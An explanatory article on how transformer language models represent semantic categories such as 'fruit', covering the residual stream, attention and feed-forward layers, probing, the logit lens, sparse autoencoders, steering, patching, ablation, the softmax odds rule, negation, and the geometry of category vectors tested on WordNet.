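# Semantic categories inside transformer language models: how they are represented, how they change the output, and how they are located

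## Categories, tokens and the parts of a transformer

A semantic category is a class of things grouped by meaning, such as fruits or vehicles. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are neural networks that turn each piece of a text into a long list of numbers and revise those lists layer by layer. A model can pick the fruit out of a list of words even though no line of its code defines a fruit, so the numbers must somehow distinguish peaches from buses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study how the network represents this distinction, where it does so, and whether the output depends on it.

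A prompt from *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient test case. It begins with "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", then gives the instruction "Find the fruit in the options presented above", and ends with the line "Answer:". The correct continuation is " Peach", with a leading space.

### From text to vectors

The space matters because a transformer processes tokens rather than words. A tokeniser first cuts the text into these tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 of them. A common word is usually one token, which includes the space before it, while rarer words are split into several. In another of Sen Sharma and colleagues' prompts, the answer is "Ukulele", and the model should produce the token " Uk" next. A class of words therefore does not correspond exactly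 to a class of tokens, because " Uk" is not an instrument and could also begin other words. Anyone measuring how strongly a model favours "instrument tokens" has to decide how to treat such fragments, and the simplest option is to use only words that are a single token.

For each token the model looks up a vector, the token's embedding, in a table that it learned during training. In the largest version of GPT-2 the vector has 1,600 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that token's position. Every layer then changes the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its feed-forward layer, and both changes are additions:

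$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

This view of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and every component's output.

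A vector with 1,600 numbers can represent many properties at once. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose vector may hold "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" together, and calls each such property a feature. The usual hypothesis, explained in Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is that a feature is a direction in the vector space. The reason is that a transformer mostly adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, which makes it easy to write information along a direction and read it back. On this hypothesis, "is a fruit" is a category vector, a direction with a magnitude, that the model can add to the stream at " Peach" alongside the other information there.

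### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including that one. The inner product of query and key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

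Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and the matrices $W_V$ (value) and $W_O$ (output) determine what it takes from position $j$ and in what form it adds this to position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

In the example, the model has to produce its answer at the final colon. Suppose a head there has a query that represents "is a fruit", and the keys at the list items represent the items' classes. The inner product will then be large at " Peach" and small at " Bus", so the head will attend to " Peach". Sen Sharma and colleagues call heads of this kind filter heads. The head might copy the identity of the word, or only the fact that the answer is the second item, in which case another head has to look up the word.

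Under the condition $j \le i$, the model computes the vector at " Peach" only from "Options: Bus, Peach". That vector can include the information that a peach is a fruit, but not that a peach is what the user wants, because the instruction comes afterwards. If the instruction came before the list, the model could mark each item as a match or a non-match as soon as it processes that item.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over its neurons:

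$$\text{feedforward}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron $u$ has an input vector that detects a pattern and an output vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to how well the pattern fits. The non-linear function $g$ roughly switches the neuron off when the fit is poor. For example, a neuron could respond to the embeddings of " Peach", " Plum" and " Mango" and add the category vector for fruit. Recent models use a second set of input weights, and all of them rescale the stream vector before each block. Most analyses leave the rescaling out of their formulas or fold it into the neighbouring weights.

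### From the last vector to a word

After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position with the unembedding vectors, of which there is one for every token in the vocabulary. The inner product of the final state $x$ with the unembedding vector $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, its raw score. The softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$z_w = x \cdot u_w, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

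In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 4 for " Peach", 2 for " Bus" and 1 for " Pen" give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If a component lowers the logit of " Bus" from 2 to −1, the probability of " Peach" rises to about 95%, although its own logit is unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a model has promoted the right answer or suppressed a wrong one.

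Like the residual stream, the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's components. If a head adds the vector $c$ to the final position, its direct contribution to the logit of " Peach" is $c \cdot u_{\text{Peach}}$, where $u_{\text{Peach}}$ is the token's unembedding vector. One can compute this contribution separately for every head and neuron. A vector that has a positive inner product with the unembedding vectors of all fruits will raise all their logits.

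### Three meanings of "category"

"The model represents the category fruit" can mean at least three things. The category can be the class of a token in the input, the class the prompt asks for, or the class of the next token. Each of these is "fruit" somewhere in the example, but not at the same places.

| Position | Class of the token there | Class asked for so far | Class of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
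| " Bus" | vehicle | none | punctuation (a comma) |
| " Peach" | fruit | none | punctuation (a comma) |
| " fruit" in the instruction | name of a class | fruit | preposition (" in") |
| the colon after "Answer" | punctuation | fruit | fruit |

At " Peach" the input token is a fruit and the model has to predict a comma, while at the colon the input is punctuation and the model has to predict a fruit. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *interpreting GPT* (2020) that each position starts with its own token and must end with a prediction of the next one, so the longer the vector resembles the input, the fewer layers remain to turn it into the output.

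The difference between input and output is clearer in a transformer with no layers, a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues. Such a model multiplies a token's embedding directly by the unembedding vectors, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. The embedding of "Barack" then needs a large inner product with the unembedding vector of "Obama". Similarly, the embedding of " Peach" would line up with the unembedding vectors of whatever tends to follow the word "peach", and there is no particular reason for these to be fruits. In a real model this direct path is only one contribution among many, but a direction that means "this token is a fruit" still need not be the direction that means "the next token will be a fruit".

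Changing the task separates the class asked for from the class of the next token, which are harder to tell apart when both are "fruit", as they are at the final colon. In one of Sen Sharma and colleagues' prompts, the list is "Trombone, Flute, Guitar, Train, Car" and the question is how many of them are vehicles. The class asked for is "vehicle", but the next token is a number, " Two". In a multiple-choice version, the user wants a piece of clothing, the dress is labelled d, and the next token is that letter. A model that could only make vehicle words more likely would fail at counting vehicles.

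### How researchers look for a category

Six methods are common in this field. Researchers use probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders to read the vectors of an ordinary run. They use steering, activation patching and ablation to intervene in a run, changing an internal state after the model has computed it and then letting the run continue.

Training a probe is the most direct way to test whether a class can be read from a vector. A researcher collects vectors at the item positions of many lists, labels each "fruit" or "not fruit", and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label. If the probe classifies new items correctly, the class is readable. However, the probe may have learned the classification itself, relying little on what the model represents, so Ferrando and colleagues mention, among other checks, training the same probe on randomised labels for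 comparison.

The logit lens shows which tokens a vector would favour if the model stopped at that point. It needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding vectors, as if it were the final state. Applied at the colon in each layer, it might show where " Peach" becomes the top prediction. But it reveals only information that is already in the form of a prediction. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model translating the French word "nourriture" into English. The model may well represent the fact that the word is French, but the lens is unlikely to show this, because the next token is "food". For the same reason, the lens could fail to show that the model represents " Peach" as a fruit in the middle of the list, where the next token is a comma.

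Unlike a probe, which can find only a class chosen beforehand, a sparse autoencoder lists the features in a vector without needing one. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large stock. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the stock as typically 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions in the vector. It is that large because models appear to pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions. The researcher then labels a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. If they are all about fruit, the label is "fruit".

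Steering tests whether a direction can affect the output. The researcher adds a vector $v$, scaled by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream as the model runs, changing $x$ to $x + \alpha v$. The vector is often the average state over prompts that involve fruit minus the average over prompts that do not. If fruit words then become more likely, the direction can promote them.

Researchers use activation patching to find which internal state carries a particular piece of information. In this example, the first run uses the fruit prompt, and the second uses a different list, "Train, Mango, Chair, Pencil", with an instruction to find the furniture. The researcher copies the state at the final colon, at one layer, from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from " Chair" to " Mango", that state carried the request for a fruit. If it changes to " Peach", which is not in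 the second list, the state carried the finished answer. The second prompt needs a different list because, with the same list, the answer would be " Peach" in both cases.

Ablation tests what a model can no longer do without a given part. The researcher replaces the output of a head or neuron with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks whether the model can still do the task. Zeros are more likely than averages to put the model into a state that never occurred in training, and a failure is then only weak evidence that the task depends on that part. Researchers can also ablate a single direction $v$ from a state vector $x$. If $v$ has length one, $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$ removes the component of $x$ along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. A part may contribute to the task even if ablating it doesn't reduce performance, because other components sometimes make up for the loss.

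### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from an activation, and the model uses it if changing it changes the output. Zhang and colleagues state that decodable information is not necessarily used. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) traces this warning to work by Hewitt and Liang from 2019 and by Elazar and colleagues from 2021.

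A probe can sometimes decode a category that the model does not use. Suppose an invented model has a residual stream with only three numbers per position, and the first is +1 if the token there is a fruit and −1 if it is not. Suppose also that every weight that multiplies this first number is zero, including those in the queries, keys and values, the neurons' input vectors and the unembedding vectors. A probe could separate fruits from other things without error, but changing the first number would not change any logit. Real models are less tidy, but something similar can happen in them. Each token has its own embedding, so a flexible enough probe could read any property of the token from that embedding, whether or not any later computation depends on the property.

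A small change to the invented model shows that a model can use a class to different degrees. In this version, the model chooses between two tokens. The first token's logit is always 5, and the second's is 2 after a fruit and 1 after anything else. The second token's probability is then 4.7% after a fruit and 1.8% otherwise. One can read the class from the logits, and changing it shifts the probabilities, but the first token is always the most likely. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a counterexample of this type. Whether the class counts as used depends on whether the experimenter records probabilities or only the top answer.

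A linear probe can also miss a category that the model uses. Suppose the first two numbers are each +1 or −1, and a token is a fruit exactly when they match. A linear probe applies a single cut-off to a weighted sum of the two, and no such cut-off separates fruits from the rest. The plain sum, for instance, is 2 or −2 for a fruit and 0 for anything else, so the fruits lie on both sides of the other tokens. Yet two neurons could compute the rule, one firing when the sum is above 1 and the other when it is below −1, and the output could depend on it entirely. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a paper on image models that count objects, treats what information is present and what the model uses as questions that need separate tests.

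Some papers define "used" differently. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures how much information about the correct next token can be read out with the model's own unembedding vectors, and compares this with what a trained probe can extract. This measure is closer to a logit lens than to an intervention. If a class is represented at " Peach" in an early layer and a later head depends on it to find the answer, the class might score near zero on this measure, even though removing it would ruin the answer.

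Interventions, particularly steering, can also mislead. Suppose the first invented model had an extra neuron that activated only when the first number was above 10. The neuron would never activate in ordinary runs, where the number is +1 or −1. A researcher who added 20 to the number would see the output change and might conclude that the model uses the class, even though the change came only from a neuron that no real text would activate.

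## How one added vector raises or lowers the probability of a whole class

A vector added to the final state can shift the logits of many tokens at once. The softmax turns this shift into a change in the odds of the class, meaning its total probability $p_C$ divided by the probability of everything else. Suppose a component adds a vector $c$ whose inner product with the unembedding vector of every fruit is $a$, and with that of every other token is zero. Each fruit's logit rises by $a$, so its exponential grows by the factor $e^a$, while the exponentials of the other tokens stay as they were:

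$$\frac{p'_C}{1-p'_C} = \frac{\sum_{w\in C} e^{z_w+a}}{\sum_{v\notin C} e^{z_v}} = e^{a}\,\frac{p_C}{1-p_C}, \qquad p'_C=\frac{e^a p_C}{1+(e^a-1)\,p_C}$$

The vector thus multiplies the odds of the class by $e^a$. It does not change the relative odds of any two fruits, because both are multiplied by the same factor. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. Raising both logits equally does not change the ratio of their probabilities.

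The formula holds for any set of tokens, even one with no common meaning. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves it for watermarking. There, a program adds a constant to the logits of a pseudo-random "green list" of tokens so that a detector can later recognise the text. The program can raise any list because it edits the logits directly. A model has to produce the shift with a vector, so it matters whether the tokens have something in common.

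### Worked numbers

A class with a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. Setting $a = 2$ multiplies those odds by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, to 0.82, which raises the probability to about 45%. Setting $a = -2$ divides the original odds by the same factor, which lowers the probability to about 1.5%.

The same shift changes a class's probability far less when that probability starts near 0 or 1. A class at 0.01% rises only to 0.07%, and would need $a = 9.2$ to reach 50%. A class at 99% rises to 99.9%. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the green list with an added constant, relies on this because the constant hardly affects the choice when one token is nearly certain.

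A class can also gain a lot of probability without changing the model's top answer. Suppose the 10% consists of " Peach" at 5%, " Plum" at 3% and " Mango" at 2%, and " Bus" has 60%. After a shift of 2, the fruits together have 45% and " Bus" has 37%, but " Peach" has only 23%. A model that always outputs its most likely token would keep answering " Bus" until $a$ passed 2.5.

As $a$ grows without limit, the output distribution approaches what one would get by sampling from the unmodified model and discarding every token that is not a fruit. A very negative $a$ removes the fruits and raises the probability of every other token by the same factor, whether or not that token is relevant.

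Raising the logits of all fruits by 2 gives exactly the same output probabilities as lowering the logits of all other tokens by 2, so promotion and suppression are as hard to tell apart for a class as for a single token. Researchers therefore need a reference point. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary. If GPT-2's vocabulary held 100 fruits, both changes would then be measured as an increase of 1.996 for fruits and a decrease of 0.004 for everything else, which one would naturally call promotion of fruits.

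### Uneven shifts

A real vector is unlikely to raise every fruit token by exactly the same amount and leave all other tokens unchanged. In the largest GPT-2, its 1,600 numbers would have to satisfy 50,257 conditions, one per token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives the general result that an output layer with far fewer dimensions than tokens cannot produce arbitrary probability distributions. How close categories come to the ideal depends on how training has arranged the unembedding vectors. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that a category vector change only its own concept.

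If the vector raises token $w$ by its own amount $a_w$, the odds of the class change by a ratio of two averages:

$$\frac{\text{new odds}}{\text{old odds}} = \frac{\text{average of } e^{a_w} \text{ over members}}{\text{average of } e^{a_v} \text{ over non-members}}$$

Each average weights tokens by their probability before the change. Suppose a fruit vector raises the logits of fruits by 2 but also raises those of vegetables by 1, and vegetables hold half of the non-fruit probability. The odds of a fruit then grow by a factor of about 4 instead of 7.39, and the total probability of fruits rises from 10% to 31% instead of 45%.

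Small differences within the class matter more as the vector gets longer. Suppose each unit of strength raises the logit of " Peach" by 1.0 and that of " Plum" by 1.2. " Peach" starts at 5% and " Plum" at 3%, but at strength 10 " Plum" is more than four times as likely as " Peach". A token's probability rises only while its own boost exceeds the probability-weighted average boost over all tokens. That average increases as " Plum" becomes more likely, so " Peach" eventually declines. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves the general pattern for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate subset of the vocabulary. The probability of the target class keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, while most of its individual tokens rise, peak and then decline. A researcher who tracked only " Peach" could wrongly conclude that a strong fruit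 vector had stopped working.

### Final normalisation

The formulas so far leave out a step. Before a transformer multiplies the final state by the unembedding vectors, it divides the state by a scale $\sigma$. In RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Qwen models, $\sigma$ is proportional to the length of the vector. There is also a learned weight for each coordinate, which one can fold into the unembedding vectors without changing any logit, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows. The scale does not fold in, because it depends on the state itself:

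$$z'_w = \frac{u_w\cdot x + u_w\cdot c}{\sigma(x+c)}$$

Adding $c$ therefore contributes a new term to each logit and, by changing the length of the state, rescales the logits that were already there. In the earlier three-token example, the logits were 4 for " Peach", 2 for " Bus" and 1 for " Pen". If $c$ is as long as $x$, at right angles to it, and has an inner product of zero with every unembedding vector, the sum is $\sqrt 2$ times as long as $x$. The logits then shrink to 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7, and the probability of " Peach" drops from 84% to 73%, even though $c$ carries no information about fruit.

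Some neurons appear to do this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 that write almost entirely into directions nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors. This lengthens the state but hardly changes any logit directly. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling such neurons makes almost no difference in versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, as expected if they act through normalisation. Such a neuron can flatten the distribution and so make an unlikely class more probable. That is a reason to measure a category's effect in logit differences as well as probabilities, although rescaling changes those differences too.

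Researchers often hold $\sigma$ at its value from the unmodified run, as *The Hydra Effect* does. The contributions of the components then add up exactly, and the odds rule applies again. This is reasonable for a short vector but fails badly for a very long one, because $c$ then dominates both the numerator and the scale. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the logits in that case approach those of the added vector alone, whatever the prompt, so the probability of the class levels off, possibly below 100%.

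### Adding the vector in an earlier layer

No heads or feed-forward layers follow the final state, so adding a vector $c$ there doesn't change any of their outputs. If $c$ is added earlier, every later head and feed-forward layer receives a different input, and the final state becomes $x + c + R(c)$, where $R(c)$ is the sum of the changes in their outputs. $R(c)$ can have a larger effect than $c$ itself. It may strengthen the shift, for instance when $c$ makes a head attend to fruits in the prompt, or partly cancel it.

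*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* derives that when a small vector is added at an earlier layer, the change in a token's logit, averaged over contexts, is still approximately an inner product. The added vector is multiplied with an earlier-layer counterpart of the token's unembedding vector, which takes the later layers' response into account. This counterpart need not point in the same direction as the unembedding vector, so a direction that effectively raises the probability of fruit words at layer 10 may show no clear connection to fruit through the logit lens.

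Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained single vectors to improve a model's mathematics and found that the effect differed between layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of the token "To" at the start of an answer. Vectors trained at other layers shifted the final state in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the last-layer shift (1 would be the same direction, 0 a right angle).

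*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that align with examples of a concept but make the model express that concept less when a researcher adds them. A direction that detects a category well therefore will not necessarily make the model express it more.

Still, the odds rule often describes steering from middle layers well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model steering as a change in the prior odds of a concept, with log-odds that shift in proportion to the vector's length. Examples in the prompt add evidence, also measured in log-odds. Their fitted model predicted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to yes-or-no questions about personas at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. The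 test covered personas rather than classes of words, and a good fit to the output is only weak evidence of how steering works inside the model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found effective vectors that were 77 times as long as the model's own change of state in one case and 26 times as long in another. The same vectors had little effect when scaled to the size of the model's own change.

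### What a model needs in order to make the shift itself

Without an experimenter to add $c$, a model has to compute from the prompt which class to shift and in which direction. One example is the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", from *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

First, the model has to detect both the cue and the "not". An early feed-forward neuron could respond to the embedding of " amphibian", but if the tokeniser splits the word, an attention head must combine the pieces before a neuron can detect it.

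Attention heads then have to carry this information to the last position. They may copy the category and the operator separately, or copy the two already combined from the position of " amphibian".

Some component has to combine "not" with the category. A neuron could do this by firing only when both are present, which is a logical AND. With one neuron for every pair of features, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a feed-forward layer can represent all the pairs with far fewer neurons if only a few features are active at a time. Attention can also combine information, since "not" could change where a head attends while the category determines what information the head takes from there.

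Some head or neuron must write a vector that has similar inner products with the unembedding vectors of many tokens in the class. Without such a vector, a model can still raise the probabilities of those tokens, but it has to raise each one separately.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes how attention heads contribute to completing "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to the words for the relation and raise the logits of many countries, whichever landmark the prompt names. Other heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of tokens such as "Rome" and "Italy". Both groups raise "Italy", so no component has to combine the two cues. The first group makes countries as a class more likely, and the second favors Italy among them, which an equal increase for every country could not do.

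### Why "not" cannot simply be added

Zhou and colleagues point out that negation does not fit this additive pattern, because "not" applies to any concept and so carries no information by itself about the answer. Suppose inserting "not" always added the same amount $n_w$ to the logit of token $w$, whatever came after it. In "An animal that is an amphibian is a", " frog" should rank higher than " dog", and inserting "not" should reverse the order, which requires $n_{\text{dog}} > n_{\text{frog}}$. If "mammal" replaces "amphibian", " dog" should rank higher without "not" and " frog" should rank higher with it, which requires $n_{\text{frog}} > n_{\text{dog}}$. No fixed amounts satisfy both requirements. RMSNorm does not remove the contradiction, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order.

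Negation can work as an operator that changes the contribution of the word it negates. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, reached this conclusion for an older family of word-vector models. In their analysis, "not" has a vector of zero and acts only as a function. It keeps the part of the negated word's vector that gives the domain, such as colour, and reverses and shrinks the part that gives the value, so "not blue" is still a colour.

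People use "not" to suggest alternatives as well as to reverse a category. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017), in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, observe that "This is not a dog" suggests a wolf far more than a screwdriver, though neither is a dog. They propose treating negation as a function that returns a probability distribution over alternatives. Subtracting the dog class evenly could not produce this preference, because it leaves the odds of " wolf" against " screwdriver" unchanged. The preference might instead come from the mention of a dog, which could make related animals more likely with or without the "not".

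### Rival mechanisms

A model can move its output toward a class in at least three ways. It can add one shared category direction, or it can boost each member separately, with different neurons for peaches and plums. If the prompt contains the candidates, attention can also select a member and copy it, as the filter heads do in the options prompt. The first two ways are similar because many separate boosts add up to a single vector in the residual stream. A researcher can distinguish them by disabling one component and checking which members lose their boost.

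Moving away from a class also has three candidate mechanisms. Subtraction reverses the category direction. Construction builds a representation of "not Y" that promotes the alternatives. Suppression uses heads like the one in *Copy Suppression* (2023), which lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to. Such a head could lower " amphibian" without lowering " frog", because " frog" never appears in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues test construction against suppression, but they define suppression more broadly. In their version, the model promotes everything related to "animal" and then lowers the amphibians among them.

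The output alone can make these hard to tell apart. In this invented example the model starts with the probabilities in the first row:

| | Mammals | Birds | Amphibians | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "not" takes effect | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Amphibians lowered by 2 | 46% | 31% | 8% | 15% |
| Mammals and birds raised by 2 | 53% | 35% | 10% | 2% |

The odds of a mammal against an amphibian are identical in the last two rows. An experiment that records only the logit difference between " dog" and " frog" gives the same result for both, and only the unrelated tokens in the last column separate them. To distinguish the mechanisms, researchers have to look inside, where each makes different predictions:

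| Mechanism | Probing | Activation patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared category direction | A probe for the requested class at the output position also works for members left out of its training | Copying the part of the state along this direction into another prompt raises all members, including ones in neither prompt | Removing the direction lowers all members together |
| Separate boosts to members | Boosts to individual members are readable, but a probe trained on some transfers poorly to others | Copying one component's output raises one member or a few | Disabling one component lowers only its own members |
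| Attention selects members in the prompt | Each item's class is readable at the item, and the requested class at the output position | Copying the request into a prompt with another list selects the matching item from that list | Without the heads the model fails to pick from a list but can still name a member unprompted |
| Subtraction of the category direction | The state at the output position lies on the opposite side of the Y direction from an affirmative prompt | Restoring the affirmative value along that direction brings back Y, with the odds among alternatives unchanged | Removing the direction raises Y's members together |
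| Construction of the complement | The alternatives, or "not Y" as a unit, are readable before the final layers | Copying the state into a prompt without "not" raises the alternatives | The alternatives lose their boost, while Y's own logits change little |
| Suppression of attended tokens | Y is readable where the head attends, and nothing need represent "not Y" | Putting another word's state at that position lowers that word instead | Disabling the heads raises the attended word, but not members absent from the prompt |

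These predictions are for each mechanism on its own, but a model may use several at once. Their effects then add in log-odds, so ablating one can change the probability too little to reveal its effect. Suppose two components each lower a class's log-odds by 2. Together they reduce its probability from 10% to 0.2%. Disabling one raises the probability only to 1.5%, a change of little more than one percentage point, even though this removes half of the shift in log-odds.

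## The geometry of categories in a model's output vectors

How evenly one vector can raise the scores of a category's tokens depends on how the unembedding vectors are arranged. Choe and colleagues study this arrangement in theory and then in two open models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They begin by requiring that a category vector change only its own concept.

The requirement applies to concepts that can vary freely alongside the target, which Choe and colleagues call causally separable. A word's language and its gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The requirement also applies to choices within the target class, so a vector for "animal" must leave unchanged the odds of French against English and the odds of a mammal against a bird. It can't cover every other concept, because a model that mentions animals more often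 will also mention dogs more often.

### A common space for contexts and tokens

The final state belongs to a context and an unembedding vector to a token. One can transform both without changing the model's output. For any invertible matrix $A$ and any fixed vector $m$, let

$$g_w = A(u_w - m), \qquad \tilde{x} = A^{-\top}x, \qquad \tilde{x}\cdot g_w = x\cdot u_w - x\cdot m$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. But the angle between two tokens' vectors depends on $A$, so anyone who claims that two categories are at right angles has to justify their choice of $A$.

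Choe and colleagues look for a transformation $A$ that puts causally separable concepts at right angles, and they call the inner product of the transformed vectors the causal inner product. The transformation also makes contexts and tokens comparable, so the direction that moves a context from male to female is the same as the direction from $g_{\text{king}}$ to $g_{\text{queen}}$.

They estimate $A$ by whitening the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting the vocabulary's average vector and multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. The whitened vectors vary equally in every direction. If the boosts that a "French" vector gives to the tokens are uncorrelated, across the vocabulary, with the boosts from a "female" vector, whitening puts the two vectors at right angles.

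### From isolation to lengths and right angles

The tokens " dog" and " cat" are both animals, so adding the animal vector $c$ must not change the odds between them. By the odds rule for the softmax, this requires $c\cdot g_{\text{dog}} = c\cdot g_{\text{cat}}$. The same argument applies to any two animals, and to any two tokens that are not animals. The vector therefore has one inner product with all animals and a lower one with everything else. Moving the origin $m$ makes the lower value zero.

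Any positive multiple of $c$ would also raise animals, so the demand by itself gives a direction without a length. Choe and colleagues pick the multiple whose inner product with each member equals its own squared length. Every animal then projects exactly onto the tip of the animal vector. With lengths in place, one can add and subtract category vectors, as in this invented model with two-dimensional vectors:

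| Token | Its vector | Animal (2, 0) | Mammal (2, 2) | Bird (2, −2) | Mammal minus animal (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " dog" | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| " owl" | (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| " bus" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are inner products, which are also the changes in logits when one adds the vector at the top of the column. The animal vector raises " dog" and " owl" equally. "Mammal minus animal" raises " dog", lowers " owl" and leaves " bus" alone, so it only changes which animal the model names. The animal vector must not affect that choice, and under the causal inner product this means that the two are at right angles:

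$$c_{\text{animal}}\cdot(c_{\text{mammal}} - c_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

By similar reasoning, the animal vector and the difference "animal minus plant" are both at right angles to "bird minus mammal". The difference between the animal and mammal vectors is also at right angles to the difference between the mammal and dog vectors. The vector for a specific category is therefore the vector for the general category plus a perpendicular vector that makes it more specific.

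A set of classes such as {mammal, bird, fish} forms a polytope, the shape whose corners are the class vectors. If the model can produce any probability distribution over the classes, this shape must be a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. If the three vectors lay on one line, no shift along it could make fish more probable without changing the odds of mammal against bird. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more probable and leaves those odds unchanged.

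All these results assume that a model has vectors that satisfy the demand. Choe and colleagues expect training to produce vectors that satisfy it only approximately, so that the inner products scatter around the predicted values with a spread that is small compared with the gap between members and non-members.

### Tests on WordNet

The classes for the tests come from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and links each group to a more general one. Choe and colleagues treat each group as a class that contains the words below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They keep the classes with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which leaves 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes.

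They estimated a vector for each class from 70% of its words and held out the other 30%. Their estimator multiplies the class average by the inverse of the covariance within the class, which favours directions along which the members barely differ. The theory predicts that a word's inner product with the class vector, divided by the vector's squared length, is 1 for members and 0 for other words. In Gemma-2B, this ratio averaged close to 1 for held-out words in most classes and close to 0 for random words.

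As a control, Choe and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that the list of mammals was paired with arbitrary vectors. The held-out words then had values near 0. This control is needed because a space with 2,048 dimensions has a direction that fits almost any 35 training words, but the direction carries over to new words only if the vectors in the class have something in common.

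The vectors of related classes, such as mammal and bird, also pointed in similar directions, and shuffling removed this similarity. Choe and colleagues attribute the similarity to the animal component that the vectors share, but their theorems do not determine the angle between such vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the mammal and bird vectors are at right angles because their refinements point in opposite directions, which cancels the shared component's contribution to the inner product.

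The central prediction also held. The cosine similarity between a parent vector and "child minus parent" was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. Results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same. Without whitening, the similarity was not close to 0.

To test isolation directly, Choe and colleagues added a vector for a contrast between two classes and calculated how the logit differences between pairs of words changed. In each row of this table, the second contrast is a choice within one side of the first:

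| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast within one side | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

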